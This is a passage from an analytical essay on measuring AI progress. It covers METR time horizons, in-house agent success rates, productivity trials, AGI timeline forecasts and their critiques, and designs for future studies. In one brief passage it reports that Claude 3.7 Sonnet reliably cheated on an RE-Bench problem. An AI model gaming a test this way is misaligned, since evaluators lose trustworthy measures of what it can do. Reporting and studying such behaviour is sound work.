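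The trend also depends on the choice of success rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. In the table, the 80 percent horizon hardly changes between March and October, but the 50 percent horizon grows by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. METR's November update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. In-house progress was somewhat slower by this measure, and changes in what researchers delegated could account for the difference.

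### What could explain the gap

Impossible requests matter most at high success rates. Benchmark makers try to remove tasks that nobody can solve, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or reproduce a result that was a fluke. If 30 percent of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent on the full set. Excluding those requests would raise OpenAI's 80 percent horizon nearly fivefold, to 1 hour 17 minutes, but METR's figure would still be roughly four to five times as long.

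Other requests are possible but, unlike METR's self-contained tasks, leave out information the agent needs, such as a decision from a meeting or a colleague's reason for an odd setting. An agent that fails without that information may be capable of the work, but the company still has an unfinished task, and writing down all the context takes a researcher's time.

The two sets of figures may also be based on people who know the code to different degrees. METR's contractors, who were new to its code, took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, a task estimated at 2 hours 13 minutes could take a METR contractor 11 to 40 hours. METR's 27 hours falls within that range, so this difference alone could explain the whole gap at 50 percent success. Nobody has checked OpenAI's estimates by timing people, so they could also be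 too high or too low.

Naam discusses three objections in an addendum: that the capability index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks are impossible. His argument that the gap is widening partly answers the third. A constant share of impossible tasks would lower the in-house figures throughout the period, so it could not by itself explain a widening gap.

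He points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. But even if Anthropic is ahead, its lead is unlikely to explain much of the gap. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to account for a factor of 33, but the two companies' best models have had similar scores on the capability index.

Naam is right that METR's time horizons don't measure how long a job a researcher can leave to an AI unsupervised. He has much thinner evidence for his stronger claim, that progress is far slower on real work than on benchmarks. That evidence relies on the 80 percent success level and covers only a few months, during which researchers were changing how they used their agents. Anyone who uses METR's trend to predict when AGI will arrive has to decide how much to allow for the gap between benchmarks and real work.

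### Long projects in mathematics

Some of the longest projects agents have completed are in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its paper *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the proof in 11 days. They used Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

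In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

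Both projects were far larger than the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which OpenAI's agents usually failed without help. In both, a program can check every step, so agents find out about their errors at once and can undo them, as in MirrorCode. The length of the project therefore matters much less.

Formalisation is also easy to divide among many agents. Mathematicians can state an intermediate result exactly, and once one agent has proved it, the others can use it without reading the proof. Both projects had an existing human proof as a guide. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but a statement is much shorter than its proof.

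Research that produces new mathematics can be more fragile. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that relied on it, The Rundown AI reports. It also revised 14 others. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, but in an ordinary manuscript a reader must notice it.

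These successes are consistent with OpenAI's in-house success rates, because most AI research lacks such exact feedback. A training run may take days and give an ambiguous result, and no program can verify that an experiment was worth running.

### METR's trials with developers

Success rates also don't show whether agents save their users time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

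The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. It slowed them down, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. The slowdown result is dated, since it involved models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the misjudgement is still relevant. OpenAI's survey shows how much its researchers value their agents, and people who value a tool can be badly wrong about how much time it saves.

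Cleaning up the AI's code is one likely cause of the slowdown. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test scores with human review on 18 tasks from this trial. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, so on the shortest ones, the estimated 20 to 30 minutes of repairs would cancel out all the time saved.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and found that the original design no longer worked well. In February 2026 it reported that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small.

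Timing people also became harder once they could run several agents in parallel and do something else while they waited. METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers who had been in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase, and by 4 percent for new participants. METR considered these results unreliable and started looking for other study designs.

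One alternative is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model). The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

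Nobody has to give up AI in this design, and a fixed task prevents people from holding back their favourite ones. But the design measures one model's advantage over another, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical score, the kind of work on which agents do best.

### Research speed at Anthropic

Speeding up one task doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. If agents double the speed of programming, and programming takes up half of a project, the project still takes three-quarters as long as before. Experiments also have to wait for computing power. METR avoided this problem in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by examining whether the company's models, the end product of its research, were improving faster than before.

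The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall conclusion as roughly a doubling since October 2025, with a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

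If AI explains most of the acceleration, it accounts for more than 0.45 of the extra 0.9. The rest could come from more computing power, more staff or better ideas. METR had no comparison company that was identical except for its use of AI, so the split depends on judgement.

The trend can also be interpreted in other ways. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that the data also fitted quite well with a jump in capability when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. The distinction matters because a larger model gives a one-off gain, whereas help from AI could keep increasing.

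Data from the other companies give some reason for doubt. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argued that OpenAI should show a similar speed-up, because its models are not far behind Anthropic's. OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI and changing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This number is an imperfect measure of progress because agents might help researchers choose better experiments without running more. A shortage of computing power could also hold it down.

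Google DeepMind's evidence is more direct. In October it reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation. If heavy use of agents were enough to double the pace of research, Google should have seen some sign of it, though Anthropic may be using AI more effectively.

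Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's published assessment because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The unredacted evidence is mainly benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks, so even a confirmed doubling in the pace of improvement on those tasks could overstate how much faster the models are improving at work with less clear goals.

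## From saturated benchmarks to forecasts of AGI

Forecasters use benchmark results to estimate a date for AGI in two main ways. They can estimate when a benchmark will saturate and add time for everything it leaves out, or they can extend the time-horizon trend to the task length they think corresponds to a whole job. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, did both for the scenario *AI 2027*. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder" instead of AGI because they expected such a system to speed up the rest of AI research.

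A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any programming task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The definition doesn't require the system to decide which experiments are worth running.

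### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

The calculation starts with METR's machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of its seven problems, one because agents could succeed by luck and one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on the other five, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve with eight hours per problem. The best score at the time was about 0.6, and an S-curve with an assumed ceiling of around 2 projected a score of 1.5 in 2026. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13.

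They then listed the milestones that an agent with a score of 1.5 would still have to reach. Each milestone adds one difficulty to the one before it, so a system has to reach them in order. The forecasters estimated how many months it would take to cross each gap at the 2024 rate of AI progress. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | What the system must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Main basis |
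|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish software projects of about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | METR's trend |
| Engineering complexity | Change files that total over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 | Code size in METR's tasks, and judgement |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | RE-Bench results, and judgement |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Judgement |
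| Specialisation | Do an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Judgement |
| Cost and speed | Run in large numbers, 30 times as fast as people | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | Falling prices of AI models |
| Anything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Judgement |
| Sum of the medians, in months | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 | |

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. At the middle of Lifland's ranges, an agent that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80 percent horizon of about 2.7 hours, and the milestone would require about 90 hours. That is five doublings, or 15 months at three months each. His simulation, which also let the doublings speed up or slow down, gave a median of 18 months. Even this estimate relied partly on intuition, because METR's data had suggested a doubling time of about 4.5 months, which Lifland and Jurkovic shortened to three by judgment.

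Estimates for the feedback gap show how much judgement could change a forecast. Jurkovic estimated that letting an agent keep the best of several scored attempts was equivalent to four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench, and that this was about a third of the whole gap, which implies a total of 12 to 24 months. He expected a system that could already do very long projects to have crossed half of the gap, leaving six to 12 months, yet his median estimate was three months. Lifland thought that vague tasks shouldn't be much harder for a system that had mastered long ones. He also admitted that progress on easily scored benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effects on real work had been smaller than he expected.

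Adding up the medians gives only a rough total, because the estimates are ranges with long upper tails. Lifland's 80 percent interval for the feedback gap, for example, ran from 0.8 to 45 months. The full simulation repeatedly drew a value for every gap. It also assumed that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research and slow from the late 2020s as spending and staff grew less quickly, and it subtracted a little time because companies have better models than they release. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After allowing for influences outside the model, such as geopolitics, they settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

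FutureSearch's gaps add up to 32 months more than Lifland's, although its time-horizon gap is five months shorter. The whole difference comes from the other gaps, mostly feedback and whatever was missing from the list. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz also attributes FutureSearch's later date to different views of what superhuman coding would take. FutureSearch expected an AI system inside a company to need to remember the changing and often unstated wishes of dozens of people.

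A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the whole method, arguing that people are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps each time AI crosses the known ones. The respondent answered that earlier benchmarks had generally been much further from the real job, so it had been clearer that solving them would not be enough. But the respondent accepted chess as a warning, because people had once thought that only a machine with general intelligence could master it. Forecasters could make the same mistake with RE-Bench, whose problems are self-contained and come with a scoring program. They include an allowance for unknown gaps to cover this risk, and their median estimates for this allowance range from three to nearly 15 months.

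### Extending the time horizon

The other method skips the list of gaps and puts everything into one threshold. If H is today's time horizon, L the horizon the forecaster thinks is needed and D the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(L / H)

METR's November figures were a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about nine months (2.6 doublings) and a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months (6.2 doublings). The table also shows results for the older doubling time of seven months, and for the assumption that horizons on real work are 33 times shorter, as Naam estimated for OpenAI, but grow at the same rate.

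| Threshold | Doubling time | Wait from 27 hours | Wait if real work lags by a factor of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 3.6 months | 9 months | 28 months |
| 1 working year | 3.6 months | 22 months | 41 months |
| 10 working years | 3.6 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| 1 working month | 7 months | 18 months | 54 months |
| 1 working year | 7 months | 43 months | 79 months |
| 10 working years | 7 months | 67 months | 102 months |

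All the rows start from the same measurement. The first would put a one-month horizon in about September 2027, and the last would put ten years of real work in 2035.

Errors in the 27-hour measurement matter much less. If it is wrong by a factor of 2.3, an error ErnestScribbler considered plausible, every date in the 3.6-month rows moves by about four months. Lengthening the doubling time to seven months delays the working-year threshold by 21 months. A 33-fold lag between tests and real work adds five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate, and would add more if the lag is growing.

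Nobody knows the right threshold. In 2025, Jurkovic chose a month and a half, while Lifland chose ten years with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years. That interval spans nearly 14 doublings, which would take more than four years at 3.6 months each. Lifland set his threshold high because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and because METR's contractors are slower than the best engineers. His threshold therefore already covers much of what the benchmarks-and-gaps method lists separately, so adjusting it by a further factor of 33 would partly count the same problem twice.

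Forecasts also depend on the required success rate. METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50 percent success, but Lifland and Jurkovic set their thresholds at 80 percent. Horizons at 80 percent have usually been four to six times shorter, so a forecaster who wants that reliability has to add another seven to nine months at the faster rate.

### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed attack on these forecasts came from a computational physicist who posts as titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected above all to the choice of curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had given a weight of 40 to 45 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together add up to a limited time:

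4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value, and passes every threshold before then. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The choice of curve changes how soon a forecast reaches Lifland's threshold of ten years, which is 16.3 doublings from the forecasters' 15-minute starting horizon. These doublings take 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each, but only 37 months on the accelerating curve. Neither figure allows for AI speeding up research.

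Past data can't settle which curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three parameters, and the fits were nearly indistinguishable. Yet by 2030 one curve predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six curves, each with a plausible justification, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

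The critique also found that the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation did not use the RE-Bench curve. The forecasters had instead entered their own date ranges for saturation. Lifland's range extended to January 2031, although the fitted curve reached saturation in 2026 or early 2027. The write-up listed these ranges, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have thought that the curve produced the result.

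In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters conceded several mistakes and said they had paid titotal $500 for finding them. One was a bug in how the simulation sped up research, and fixing it delayed Lifland's median by about nine months. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, his median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

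They continued to defend superexponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, because planning and correcting mistakes work in much the same way at any length.

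The first argument is weaker than it looks. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted in April 2025 that METR scores a model on whether it succeeds rather than whether it beats people, so even a superhuman system could have a finite horizon. Even if the curve does eventually bend upward, the argument doesn't show where the bend begins. To forecast when AI will reach a horizon of one working year, a forecaster needs to know the shape of the curve between 27 and 2,000 hours, where there are almost no measurements. On this point titotal's criticism stands. The reply's case for publishing such models is more convincing, since this model's explicit assumptions allowed an outsider to find the bug.

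### The AI Futures Model

The forecasters' group, the AI Futures Project, replaced both methods at the end of 2025 with a larger simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages in which AI automates coding, then automates "research taste" (the ability to judge which experiments are worth running), and then improves itself in an intelligence explosion. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model initially gave later dates than *AI 2027*. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the model put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

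The new model still has the problem that titotal identified. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that controls whether doublings get easier could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons in this way.

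Small changes in assumptions also moved forecasts visibly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also cut the 80 percent horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

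By August the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simplified version of the forecast assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

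This threshold is easier to defend than a number of years, but the starting point is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, while METR's trial measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would push the date in the simple forecast back by a year. The group found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

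The group has also compared *AI 2027* with what happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent. By that measure the scenario was too fast, but much less so than its critics' slower curves would imply.

### The November 2026 update

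The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that assessment to calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

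All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group got these dates in several ways. Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. The group also kept only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these runs was February 2027. But the model had given this speed-up such a low probability that seeing it is also a sign that something in the model is wrong, and the runs that match it are unusual. When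 the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates became later. They looked for the error in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely confirmed METR's findings but then came to doubt this use of them. One reason is that a company whose researchers become more productive has an incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. If that supply grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

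The other doubt concerns the productivity gains that staff report. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep frontier models, which on the same assumptions implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure understates the total gain from AI, because OpenAI asked them to compare frontier models with GPT-5.2, which already contributed something. Even so, their answer makes sevenfold gains hard to believe.

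### Where the forecasts disagree

The forecasts below differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are about different things.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than AI coding | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without it | 2027 |
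| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median superforecaster 2047, median expert 2050 |

An Automated Coder in 2028 is compatible with the panel's dates, because a company could replace its programmers long before AI could do the work of every lawyer, manager and architect. The panel's medians are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century, and removing that condition could only make them later.

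Definitions explain only part of the difference. Outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding as the panel's milestone, and in one respect more so, since that milestone required only the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will do this by a date about 20 years before the panel's medians. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Some other forecasters also changed their forecasts in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

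The factual dispute is mainly about whether skill at AI research, the only field METR's assessment covered, will carry over to other fields. In the AI Futures Model, AI that outperforms experts in every field is one more milestone that automated researchers will reach. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI much later usually reject this step. They think progress in other fields will depend on slow work, such as collecting data in each one.

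Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also doubt an earlier step. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR has found that models are improving on hard-to-score work as well, but this is compatible with a growing chasm, because performance on checkable tasks could be improving faster. If Kapoor and his coauthors are right, Lifland's six-month estimate for the feedback gap is the one most likely to be far too short.

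Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. This could be true even if forecasts of when those capabilities will arrive are correct. A hospital, for example, might take ten years to reorganise around a system that could already do most of its paperwork.

Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI observes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI can expect it late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

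## What evidence would close the gap

That difference depends on how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work whose success is hard to measure. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review called this the central question about METR's November results. Researchers could answer much of it within two years if they decided in advance which results would count against each side.

### Two hypotheses and their predictions

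The carry-over hypothesis is that AI reaches each time horizon on long, open-ended work a fixed number of months after it reaches the same horizon on checkable tasks. The confinement hypothesis is that the gains stay largely within checkable tasks, so this lag keeps growing. Work counts as open-ended here if its goal is partly unclear at the start and a person has to judge whether the result is good.

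OpenAI's in-house logs give a first guess at the lag. The rough fit to its success rates gave a 50 percent horizon of 51 minutes in March 2026 and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The best models had reached similar horizons on METR's tasks in February and August 2025, so the lag was 13 months and then 14. A steady lag is consistent with the carry-over hypothesis, but this one rests on only two points. Most of the requests in the logs were too well defined to test the confinement hypothesis.

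The table projects both hypotheses forward, with the horizon on checkable tasks continuing to double every 3.6 months from METR's 27 hours. The horizon on open-ended work starts at OpenAI's 2.2 hours, which is probably too high, and doubles once a year under the confinement hypothesis.

| | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon on checkable tasks | 27 h | 270 h | 2,700 h |
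| Horizon on open-ended work, carry-over | 2.2 h | 22 h | 225 h |
| Horizon on open-ended work, confinement | 2.2 h | 4.4 h | 8.9 h |
| Lag, carry-over | 13 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| Lag, confinement | 13 months | 21 months | 30 months |

With a slope of 0.6 in METR's formula, agents would complete about 56 percent of month-long open-ended projects in November 2028 under the carry-over hypothesis and 7 percent under the confinement hypothesis. A success rate near 50 percent would therefore be strong evidence against confinement, and one below 10 percent strong evidence against carry-over. A rate of 30 percent would mean the lag had grown to about 20 months, which neither hypothesis predicts.

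Month-long projects would reveal little before then, because both hypotheses predict that agents will fail at least 85 percent of them in November 2027. Week-long projects would be more useful that year, because the predicted success rates are further apart, at 38 and 13 percent.

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is some evidence of carry-over to vague requests, although code gives an agent quick feedback even when the request is vague.

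### How many projects a study needs

To tell a 50 percent success rate from 30 percent, a study needs this many projects in each of two groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm sets z₁ at 1.96, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) sets z₂ at 0.84. The result is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90.

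Ninety month-long projects led by people would cost $1.5 million at $100 an hour, or $2.25 million at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first developer trial. For comparison, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in funding in 2026.

The cost of 90 projects led by AI is much harder to predict. If each cost $2,600, as the 19-day MirrorCode run did, the total would be $234,000. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, 90 projects of 21 working days each would cost about $43 million.

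Several changes would make the human side cheaper:

| Design | Human-led projects | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long, pass or fail | 90 | $1.5 million |
| Month-long, with partial credit | 57 | $950,000 |
| Month-long, same projects for both sides | 45 | $750,000 |
| Final week only, pass or fail | 90 | $360,000 |

Partial credit helps because a score out of 100 gives more information than a pass or fail. The figure of 57 is based on the assumptions that scores follow a bell curve and that a pass is any score above some cut-off. However, a project that is 80 percent finished may be worth nothing to the person who asked for it.

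In a paired comparison, both sides attempt the same projects, and only the projects where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. The table's figure of 45 projects is based on the assumption that one side alone succeeds on 22 percent of projects and the other alone on 2 percent, as might happen if some projects are much harder than others. If the two sides' results were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of projects needed, which would be about 96.

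Starting the agent partway through a project saves the most time. Researchers would give it a real project as it stood after three weeks, with all the files and notes, and ask it to do the last week's work. But a person would already have chosen the direction and written down what matters, which are two of the things the study most needs to test. Researchers could measure how much the person's help matters by giving some agents notes that another agent made in the first three weeks instead.

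### A fixed panel of projects

To build a panel, researchers would collect month-long projects that organisations had finished but not published, including the files as they stood on the first day. Each new generation of models would get the same starting files and the same limits. Experts would then compare the models' results with the originals without knowing which were which.

The human results already exist, so the main costs are computing and judging. Having three experts each spend a day judging one result would cost $2,400, or $108,000 for 45 projects. Burnham of Epoch AI recommends something similar on a smaller scale, with week-long projects run more like case studies, and with contests about every four months on tasks AI obviously can't do yet. Starting while models still fail gives evaluators time to settle their methods before the models improve sharply.

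Burnham and Adamczewski also propose using judges from institutions that already have them. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the regular graders marked Google's solutions anonymously, using the same process as for the students. Adamczewski suggests that AI companies pay academic reviewers to spend 5 or 10 percent of their reviewing time on papers by AI.

A panel has two weaknesses that more funding won't fix. Experts may recognise an AI's writing style, which spoils the blinding. The agents also can't question colleagues from the original project, so a failure may only show that the files were incomplete. This second problem affects every generation in the same way, so a panel is worse at measuring the level of ability than the rate of improvement, which is what separates the two hypotheses.

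### Random assignment of real projects

An organisation could instead list projects it intends to carry out anyway, set a budget, a deadline and a standard of success for each, and then randomly assign each project to be led by AI or by people. In AI-led projects, the agent would decide what to do next, and people would only answer its questions. In human-led projects, people would decide, with as much help from AI as they liked.

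Letting everyone use AI avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second developer trial. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks (METR, 2026). To guard against uneven completion rates, a new study should count every unfinished project as a failure. METR also thinks that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour made participants choosier, so a low budget can reduce the quality of the data as well as the amount.

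METR has considered assigning each developer to a single condition, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks. This design has less statistical power, so it needs more projects. If each developer contributes ten projects whose results correlate at 0.1, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, or about 170 in each group instead of 90.

The main weakness of random assignment is that no manager will use it to choose who leads the company's most important project, so a study would cover mostly projects with moderate stakes. Even so, if the success rate of AI-led projects rose from almost zero to nearly that of human-led ones by late 2028, the confinement hypothesis would be hard to defend.

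### Company logs in one format

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already publish figures on how much their agents do alone, but in units that can't be compared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the more general criticism that companies don't make "structured, standardized claims" about risk that outsiders could verify.

A common format could start from OpenAI's November study, which groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Before the agent started on each request, a company would record how long the person thought the work would take without AI. It would also record whether a program could check the result, every human intervention and the reason for it, the cost, and whether anyone was still using the result a month later. A random sample of work not given to agents would show what these records miss, such as setting research priorities, which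 OpenAI still leaves to people.

Lines of code would be a poor common measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Describing 1,000 randomly chosen requests, at five minutes each, would take staff 83 hours and cost about $8,300. Naam wants companies to compete at publishing such data, but the firm with the most impressive figures may have the most to lose by showing rivals how it got them. Companies might also count interventions differently, so each would need outsiders to classify the same few hundred examples.

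The deciding figure would be the task length at which half of requests need no intervention, calculated separately for checkable work and other work. If both lengths grew at the same rate in several companies, that would support the view that gains on checkable work carry over to other work.

### Machine analysis of transcripts

A language model can extract some of this information from existing records. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13.

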